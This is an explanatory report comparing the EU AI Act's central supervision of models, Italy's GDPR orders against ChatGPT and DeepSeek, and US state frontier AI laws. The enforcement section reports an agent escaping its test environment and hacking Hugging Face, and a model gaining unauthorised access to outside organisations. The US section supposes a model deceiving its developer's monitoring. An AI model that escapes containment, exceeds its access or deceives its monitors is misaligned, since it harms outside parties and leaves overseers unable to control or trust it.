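A fairer test would give the same application to several national authorities, without telling them one another's decisions, and compare the defects they found and the conditions they set. If the authorities turn out to be equally careful, central supervision may still be worthwhile, because host states would no longer have to rely on a regulator they cannot check. But in that case customers should not expect it to make the firms much safer.

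## The EU AI Act: one central supervisor for models, national authorities for systems

EU institutions agreed to supervise general-purpose AI models centrally when they adopted the AI Act in 2024, while in December 2026 they were still negotiating over which crypto firms to place under a central supervisor. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, and no member state acts as their home state. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are the products built on models. A high-risk system gains access to the whole EU market through the CE mark, the label that manufacturers also put on toys and machinery.

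The Act is a regulation, so governments have no implementing law in which to add extra requirements. The EU amended it in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office sole charge of more products.

### Models without a home state

Article 2 of the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A Californian developer must appoint a representative in the EU, but it has the same supervisor whether that representative is in Dublin or Paris, so it cannot choose a lenient home authority, as some regulators suspected crypto firms of doing.

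Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

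The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the figure from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the pieces of text on which they train the model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Unlike a fund's notification under the 1985 directive, this notification does not start a waiting period before sales.

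The Act states the duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it adopts a written framework for managing risks and sends the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release.

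Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may comply in other ways. The European Parliament and Council noted in the omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not certify any particular model, so a foreign regulator would have little to recognise.

### New powers, but no prior approval

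The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, it relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Mythos. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

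They began on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, set them out by article of the Act:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order the developer to take corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The corrective measures can include removing a model from the market. In September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion.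 Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer an information request is enough for a fine.

A developer may release a frontier model in the EU without prior approval from the AI Office. Stan's article says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not suspend a release during an evaluation. To stop a release, the Commission would have to find grounds for a restriction and impose it. The EU can therefore remove a model from its market, but it issues no authorisation that another country could accept in place of its own.

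### The CE mark as a passport

For high-risk systems, the Act provides something close to a passport. Suppose a company in Lisbon sells software that ranks job applicants with a model it buys from another developer. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company must manage the software's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the software against the Act's requirements. If the software passes, the company signs a declaration, registers it in an EU database and adds the CE mark.

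The software can now go on sale in all 27 member states. Unlike the managers of the invented fund Alzette Shares in 1989, the company does not have to notify the Austrian or Polish authorities, wait for a reply or pay them a fee.

But no authority has examined the software either. Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring. Some products must instead be assessed by a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a member state. These include AI in many medical devices, and biometric systems such as facial recognition if the developer has not fully applied the EU's technical standards. The notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, which gives that body a role similar to a fund's home authority. Developers may generally choose a notified body in any member state, so they can shop around for a lenient one.

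The Act also requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified after approval, unless the developer planned the change and documented it in the first assessment. The Lisbon company could document monthly retraining within set accuracy limits and then carry it out without a new assessment. If it later taught the software to judge recorded interviews, it would probably need a new one. The exception would help frontier developers less, because they often cannot predict what abilities a new version will have.

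Nobody has yet tested the high-risk rules in practice. They were due to start in August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities.

### How one state can stop a system

The CE mark gives a company the right to enter the market, but each state's market surveillance authority can still act against a system sold on its territory. Suppose the Austrian authority finds in 2028 that the Lisbon software ranks women below equally qualified men. The Act's safeguard procedure would then run as follows:

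1. The authority orders the company to correct the fault or withdraw the product, and gives it no more than 15 working days.
2. If the company does too little, Austria bans the software provisionally on 1 June and notifies the Commission and the other member states the same day.
3. The Commission and the other states have until 1 September to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and the other states must restrict the software too.
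4. If somebody objects, the Commission has until 1 December to decide. If it upholds the ban, the whole EU has to follow. If it rejects the ban, Austria must lift it.

The periods are shorter for practices the Act prohibits. An authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Unlike a host authority under the fund passport, which must wait for the fund's home authority to act first, Austria does not have to wait for Portugal. An Austrian ban on the hiring software can also spread to the entire EU, whereas a French ban on a Luxembourg fund applies only in France. The procedure therefore lets the first authority to spot a problem protect the whole EU, but if Austria is wrong, the company may lose half a year of Austrian sales before the Commission corrects the mistake.

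### Which products the omnibus moved to Brussels

The original Act let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

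For systems that developers build on their own models, there are exceptions. National authorities keep those related to regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as many of those that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The division looks like this in practice, leaving aside very large platforms:

| Product | Supervisor of the provider | Check before sale |
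|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | AI Office | The developer's own tests |
| A chatbot from the same developer | AI Office | None by an authority, unless it is a high-risk system that needs outside assessment |
| Hiring software that another company builds on that model | National authorities | The company's own conformity assessment, from December 2027 |
| A medical device containing that model | National authorities | Assessment by a notified body where medical-device law requires it, with the AI rules added from August 2028 |
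| An emotion-recognition system from the model's developer | AI Office | From December 2027, a notified body acting for the Commission, unless the developer can rely on technical standards and its own assessment |

The last row shows the closest thing in the Act to central approval of a frontier developer's product. The omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for third-party conformity assessments of the systems it supervises, although notified bodies will carry them out. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometrics may currently require such an assessment, so the procedure will not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

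For the products it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to a system and order its withdrawal. It can enforce its orders with penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

National authorities lose more power under this arrangement than host authorities did under the fund passport. If Austrian officials believe that a developer's own chatbot breaks the Act, they cannot ban it under the Act. They can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then has four months to tell them whether it will act. The Office has no deadline for the action itself, and Austria has no emergency power if the Office refuses. The officials would have to use another law, as Italy did when it applied data-protection law against ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

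The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. An office that already examines a model is well placed to judge the chatbot built on it. But the rule also puts competitors under different supervisors, who may interpret the same duty differently. A start-up in Vienna that offers a chatbot on the same model answers to national authorities, while the model's developer answers to Brussels for its own.

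### The precedent of the largest platforms

The EU had made a similar move in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs social networks, marketplaces and search engines. A platform normally answers to the member state where it has its main EU establishment, and for many of the largest American companies that is Ireland. The Digital Services Act kept this home-state rule for smaller platforms. For platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, it gave the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on systemic risks. The Commission and the home state share enforcement of their other duties.

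The main reason was that the harm from a very large platform crosses borders, while one country's regulator would bear the burden of supervising the platform. Data-protection law had also made Ireland responsible for many of the same companies, and critics had complained for years that the Irish regulator was slow. The European Parliament and Council gave much the same reason in 2026, citing the platforms' "potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

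The Commission takes over supervision at different points under the two laws. A platform stays with its home state until it has 45 million users, much as a small crypto firm would stay with its national authority under the ministers' proposal. An AI model comes under the Commission from its first day on the market, even with only a hundred customers. Supervision from the start suits frontier models better, because a single customer could do widespread damage with a model that is good at cyberattacks.

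National governments also had less to protect in AI than in finance, which probably made central supervision easier to accept. Luxembourg and Ireland have fund industries and experienced fund regulators, but no member state licensed general-purpose models before the AI Act.

### What member states may still add

According to its first recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3* explains that legislators feared diverging national rules would fragment the market. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties themselves. Still, the first recital points to full harmonisation in the areas the Act covers, so a host state could not, for example, require extra accuracy tests for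 hiring software that carries the CE mark.

The Act expressly lets states add their own rules to protect workers and to restrict biometric identification. Under Article 2(11), states may keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person. Even for those purposes, the police may use it only where national law allows, and states may restrict remote biometric identification further or ban it. The police may therefore be allowed to use the same surveillance software in one country but not in another.

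Spain uses its freedom over employment through a 2021 law that predates the Act. The law, known as the "rider law" because it also dealt with food-delivery couriers, requires companies to tell works councils how algorithms affect decisions on hiring, dismissal and working conditions. The duty falls on the employer, but a Spanish employer that buys the Lisbon software has to explain the factors the software uses, and will presumably ask the Lisbon company for them. That company then has to prepare information for Spanish customers that others may not need, as fund managers once did for individual host states.

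Italy went further with Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, which covers AI across many areas of life. Its effect on a developer varies from one provision to another:

| Italian rule | Who has to comply | Effect on an AI product sold in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work, and must tell clients about it | The professional | May reduce demand, but requires no change to the product |
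| Employers must inform workers about their use of AI | The employer | Customers may ask the developer for more information |
| Spreading harmful AI-made fakes of a person without consent is a crime, with one to five years in prison | The person who spreads them | None directly |
| Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI | Families, and in practice the service too | The developer may need to check ages and record consent |

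Article 2(11) clearly supports the rule on workers. The criminal offence is also compatible with the Act. The omnibus added an EU-wide ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and expressly allowed prosecution under national criminal law. The ban is the ninth practice on the European Commission's list of prohibited uses.

The age rule most closely resembles a host-state add-on. Suppose Italy keeps its limit of 14 while two other countries choose 15 and 16. A developer would need to know each young user's country and age and apply three rules, even though the AI Office alone supervises its chatbot under the Act. Governments would argue that they were regulating childhood and parental authority, not AI systems. The dispute would resemble the earlier one under the UCITS directive over which laws fell outside "the field governed by this Directive".

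The European Commission objected to the Italian draft in November 2024. The final law has a clause saying that it creates no new duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. The clause gives developers an argument against a strict reading of the age rule, but an Italian court would still have to decide what counts as a new duty. Italy's parliament also dropped a provision that would have required public bodies' AI systems to run on servers in Italy, which would have been a serious obstacle for foreign suppliers.

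Most of the two countries' measures regulate people who use AI at work, and a company can sell the same product in Rome, Madrid and Vienna, so the measures are not evidence that the AI market is fragmenting as the fund market did. But they show that governments have many other ways to affect a product even under a nearly complete ban on national product rules.

### The first four months of enforcement

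The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

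Most of those companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked them how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

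The AI Office soon faced harder questions after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the companies told Commission officials but not members of Parliament.

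By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

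It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. But OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

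The Commission has a counterargument. One of the Act's recitals says that a developer that builds its own model into a product on the market has generally placed the model on the market too. The recital exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A hacking attack could well affect those rights. But the recital concerns models built into existing products, and an experimental model may not be part of any product. A passport would have the same gap, because it controls what a developer may sell and not what it does in its own laboratory.

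Staffing limits how far the AI Office can check what it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, but many of those companies do not develop frontier models, so the ratio overstates the workload. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

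An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office could miss something the declarations leave out, as Luxembourg's regulator did with Luxalpha. Because the Office is the only supervisor of models, no second authority could catch the mistake.

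National authorities are further behind. Member states had to designate a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing. Some of the other 19 may have had a working authority but failed to notify the Commission. But if several still have none when the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a company could put the CE mark on faulty hiring software and sell it in countries where no authority is checking.

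## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek: host action under another law

The AI Act gives national authorities little power over a frontier developer's own chatbot, but other authorities enforce other laws that also apply to it. In March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU law that also covers foreign companies offering services to people in the EU.

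### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault might also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. It could have affected 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

The order of 30 March went well beyond the fault. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the Garante's four findings:

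- OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

The order formally imposed a temporary limit on data processing, not a ban on ChatGPT. But OpenAI could not run accounts for Italian users without processing their data, so it blocked those users. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

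The Garante's president signed the order alone, and the full board ratified it nine days later. Carlo Blengino, whose comments Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian mailing list, objected that the order gave no reasons for such extraordinary urgency.

The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April before the Garante would suspend the order. The main ones, and OpenAI's responses, were:

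| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it used personal data for training | Published one, with links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
| A way for people in Italy to object to the use of their data | Offered a form to users across Europe |
| A way to correct false information, or delete the data if correction was impossible | Offered deletion, and said it was still researching correction |
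| A legal basis for training other than the contract with the user | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| An age gate | Asked new users for their date of birth, refused those under 13, and asked those under 18 to confirm a parent's consent |
| A plan for verifying ages | Chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| An information campaign agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and notices without agreeing them first |

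ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, and OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it was excited to welcome Italian users back. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI made the additional information available to people across Europe and in some cases elsewhere.

Most of these changes affected the system around the model, such as its notices, forms and age gate, but the legal basis for training concerned how OpenAI had made the model itself. The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest. If the regulator had required consent, OpenAI could hardly have complied by adding a form, because most of the people whose data it had collected from the internet had never dealt with the company.

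### The fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks before the ban. Another €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the March fault, which OpenAI had instead reported to an authority that had no jurisdiction at the time. The remaining €5.68 million was for not carrying out the information campaign properly.

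OpenAI argued that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had taken up the chatbot as a service. The Garante replied that a company has to comply before it starts processing people's data.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the wrong authority had decided the case and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

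### How an Irish office changed the competent authority

Under the GDPR's lead-authority rule, often called the one-stop shop, a company established in one member state answers mainly to that state's data-protection authority in cross-border cases. Suppose a Canadian company sells a chatbot throughout the EU. While it has no establishment there, the Italian, French and Polish authorities can each investigate and fine it over the data of people in their own countries. If it sets up a Dublin office to run its European business, the Irish authority takes the lead.

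The lead authority resembles a fund's home authority, but the other authorities have more influence than a fund's host authorities do. The lead authority must send the other authorities its draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as an establishment under the GDPR until 15 February 2024. The Garante opened formal proceedings twenty days before that recognition and imposed the fine almost nine months after it.

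Both sides accepted that the Irish authority now led on continuing breaches, and the Garante sent it the file on ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people. The Garante kept the breaches it considered finished, such as the lack of age checks up to 30 March 2023. OpenAI had no lead authority when those breaches occurred, so in the Garante's view each national authority could still punish them.

The Tribunale di Roma rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the court answered that "mainly" did not mean "only". The court also thought that an authority's competence should not depend on whether a breach was over, because judges would then have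 to examine the substance of a case to find out which authority should have decided it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority will take up the alleged breaches. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that it will. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can, because Ireland had no connection with conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If they are right, nobody can now punish OpenAI for the way it launched ChatGPT.

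Events so far do not settle the question. By March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision on the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Either a gap in the law or ordinary delay could explain this. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment. A single judge issued the judgment, relying on a non-binding opinion, so the Court of Justice may still take a different view.

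The judgment gives foreign developers a reason to choose a home state before any authority decides a case against them. ADVANT Nctm calls that choice "a strategic lever for risk management". Christakis and Monga describe how it might work for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened a European office and had it recognised a month before an authority fined it, the fine would not stand, and neither would any other case still pending.

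### What other authorities can still do

Ireland's role as lead authority does not prevent Italy from imposing another ban. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any authority concerned take provisional measures in its own territory if it sees an urgent need to protect people. The measures can last up to three months, and the authority must explain them to the other authorities. The four-week ChatGPT ban would have fitted within that limit.

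An authority that wants a lasting measure can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, temporarily banned Meta's use of personal data for behavioural advertising in July 2023. That October the Board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

National authorities may also handle cases that affect people only in their own country and cases that the lead authority declines. The Rome court considered these exceptions and Article 66, and found that none applied to the fine.

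### DeepSeek and later orders

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot attracted millions of downloads within days (Garante, 2026). The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

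OpenAI negotiated and had ChatGPT back in Italy within a month. Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, which the Cross-Border Data Forum blames on the company's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. South Korea's experience suggests that DeepSeek could have returned to Italy. The company suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy.

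The Italian order covers only the service that the two companies run. DeepSeek has also published the weights of its model, so an Italian company could run a copy on its own servers and offer it under its own privacy policy. A host authority can therefore block a system while the model inside it remains available.

Other member states reacted less drastically. About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek, according to Christakis and Monga. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not shown that it adequately protected German users' data in China. The Digital Services Act requires both app stores to consider such reports, and a German authority can reach them more easily than it can reach a company in Hangzhou.

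Authorities have intervened against several other AI services, sometimes as the lead authority and sometimes alone:

| Service | Who acted | Company's position in the EU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, June 2024 | Ireland | Established in Ireland | Meta paused for nearly a year, then resumed with more safeguards |
| Training of the chatbot Grok on public posts on X, August 2024 | Ireland, through its High Court | X established in Ireland | X agreed to stop the disputed processing permanently |
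| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Italy | No establishment | Still banned in Italy in March 2026 |
| Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images, October 2025 | Italy | Operator based in the British Virgin Islands | Order to stop processing Italian users' data |

The two Irish interventions, which the Cross-Border Data Forum describes, protected people throughout the EU, while the Italian orders protected only people in Italy. The Irish interventions also show that a lead authority can act quickly when it wants to.

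Governments outside Europe have taken similar steps. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

### The country-of-origin rule for online services

The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 limits what host states may do on many subjects other than data protection. Under its country-of-origin rule, a company established in one member state follows that state's law when it sets up and runs an online service. Other member states may not restrict the service for reasons within the field the directive covers.

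A host state may make an exception for "a given information society service", the EU's legal term for most online services. The Garante classed ChatGPT as one. The exception is allowed only if the service harms, or seriously threatens, public policy, public health, public security or consumers, and the measure is proportionate. The host state must first ask the home state to act. If the home state does too little, the host state must notify it and the European Commission before acting. In urgent cases, the host state may act first and notify them afterwards.

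Austria tested how far this exception went with a 2021 law that required large communication platforms, including foreign ones, to set up procedures for handling complaints about illegal content and to publish regular reports. Google, Meta and TikTok, which all had their European establishments in Ireland, argued that Austria could not impose these duties on them. In *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023), the Court of Justice agreed and held that a "given" service did not include a whole category of services described in general terms, because a provider could otherwise face the laws of every country where people used its service, as well as those of its home state.

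Suppose a company in Paris offers a chatbot in Austria. If the chatbot encourages children to harm themselves and France does too little about it, Austria can use this exception to order measures against it. Austria cannot use the exception to make all foreign chatbot providers set up an Austrian complaints office.

The fund directive worked almost the other way round. It protected individual funds from a second examination, but Article 44(1) left host states' general marketing laws in force. An annex to the e-commerce directive also exempts advertising for UCITS funds from the country-of-origin rule, so host states kept their advertising rules when fund managers moved online.

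The e-Commerce Directive's country-of-origin rule would not have protected OpenAI in March 2023, because the directive leaves data protection to other laws. DeepSeek could not have relied on the rule either, since it covers only providers established in a member state. The rule matters more for general duties, such as the parental-consent requirement in Italy's AI law. A chatbot provider based in Ireland could use it to challenge that requirement, unless the courts treated the requirement as a matter of data protection.

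### Should one state be able to act alone?

The main argument for the ChatGPT order is that it worked quickly. When the Garante acted, there was no lead authority for it to wait for. Within 29 days OpenAI had introduced a training notice, a form for objections and an age gate. The Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the later fine was proportionate, but it credits the ban with concrete changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. The formal procedure took 19 months to produce that fine, which was later overturned.

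On the other hand, the 1.8 million people in Italy who used ChatGPT each month all lost access over faults that were mostly not specific to Italy, such as the missing privacy notice. Host marketing rules can be justified by local differences such as language, but this order could not. If every member state had attached its own conditions, OpenAI might have had to negotiate 27 sets of age checks and publicity campaigns. The European authorities recognised the risk and set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023.

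A government could also use privacy law as a pretext to keep out foreign competitors. The ChatGPT case shows little sign of that, since the Garante published its conditions and let the service return as soon as OpenAI reported meeting the first seven. Italy did not override another country's approval either, because nobody had approved ChatGPT.

The objection would be stronger if a home authority had already examined the product. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so Italy could issue another order even against a chatbot that only the AI Office supervises. A developer can add an age gate for one country at modest cost. But if a host authority ruled that the model's training had been unlawful, the developer might have to withdraw the model from that country or retrain it for everyone. Article 66 of the GDPR limits this risk by letting a host authority act alone to protect people for only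 three months, after which it needs the European Data Protection Board's support for lasting measures.

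## United States: state frontier AI laws and federal release decisions

The United States is a single market with no federal law on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have each written their own, and a chatbot offered online reaches customers in all three. None of these states approves models before release, so a passport would give the other states no approval to recognise. American state laws mostly punish violations afterwards, whereas EU law requires some products to pass checks before they go on sale, according to Bowen and Lölfing's *Patchwork vs Framework*. But developers still face much of the same paperwork three times, and each state's law allows federal rules to replace some of it.

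### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, but an amendment, which the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text before the act took effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 developers have to comply only with California's.

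According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws share a core template. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The example model that barely exceeds the EU threshold would need ten times as many parameters, with the same training data, to fall under the state laws.

Outsiders can't easily tell which models these are. None of the three laws requires developers to publish how many operations they used to train a model. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations, according to CSIS: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list does not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Either the list is incomplete or the threshold excludes some of the most capable models.

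The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
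|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers with full duties | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
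| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Filing and fee to operate in the state | None | Filing every two years, plus a share of the law's running costs | Yearly filing, plus a share of the law's running costs |

### What one set of documents can cover

A large developer can write one safety framework for all three states. The ten topics it must cover are almost word for word the same in California's law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), and in the other two states' laws. They include how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, protects the weights from theft, and manages risks from using its models internally. New York requires the developer to describe its practices in detail, so a framework that satisfies New York should satisfy the other two states.

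Developers can also use one document in all three states for each new model. Each state accepts a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that many developers already publish at release, if it contains the required information. Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable.

States set different deadlines for incident reports. Suppose a developer discovers at noon on Monday 7 February 2028 that its model has deceived the company's monitoring in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois must receive a report by noon on Thursday 10 February, while California allows until 22 February. (The enacted Illinois deadline is 72 hours, although CSIS gives it as 15 days.) The states ask for much the same facts, so the developer can send them all one report by Thursday, and in practice the shortest deadline applies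 nationally.

The Illinois audit adds the most extra work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

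The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The developer writes its own framework, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that promises little could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, as makers of high-risk systems can with the EU's testing bodies.

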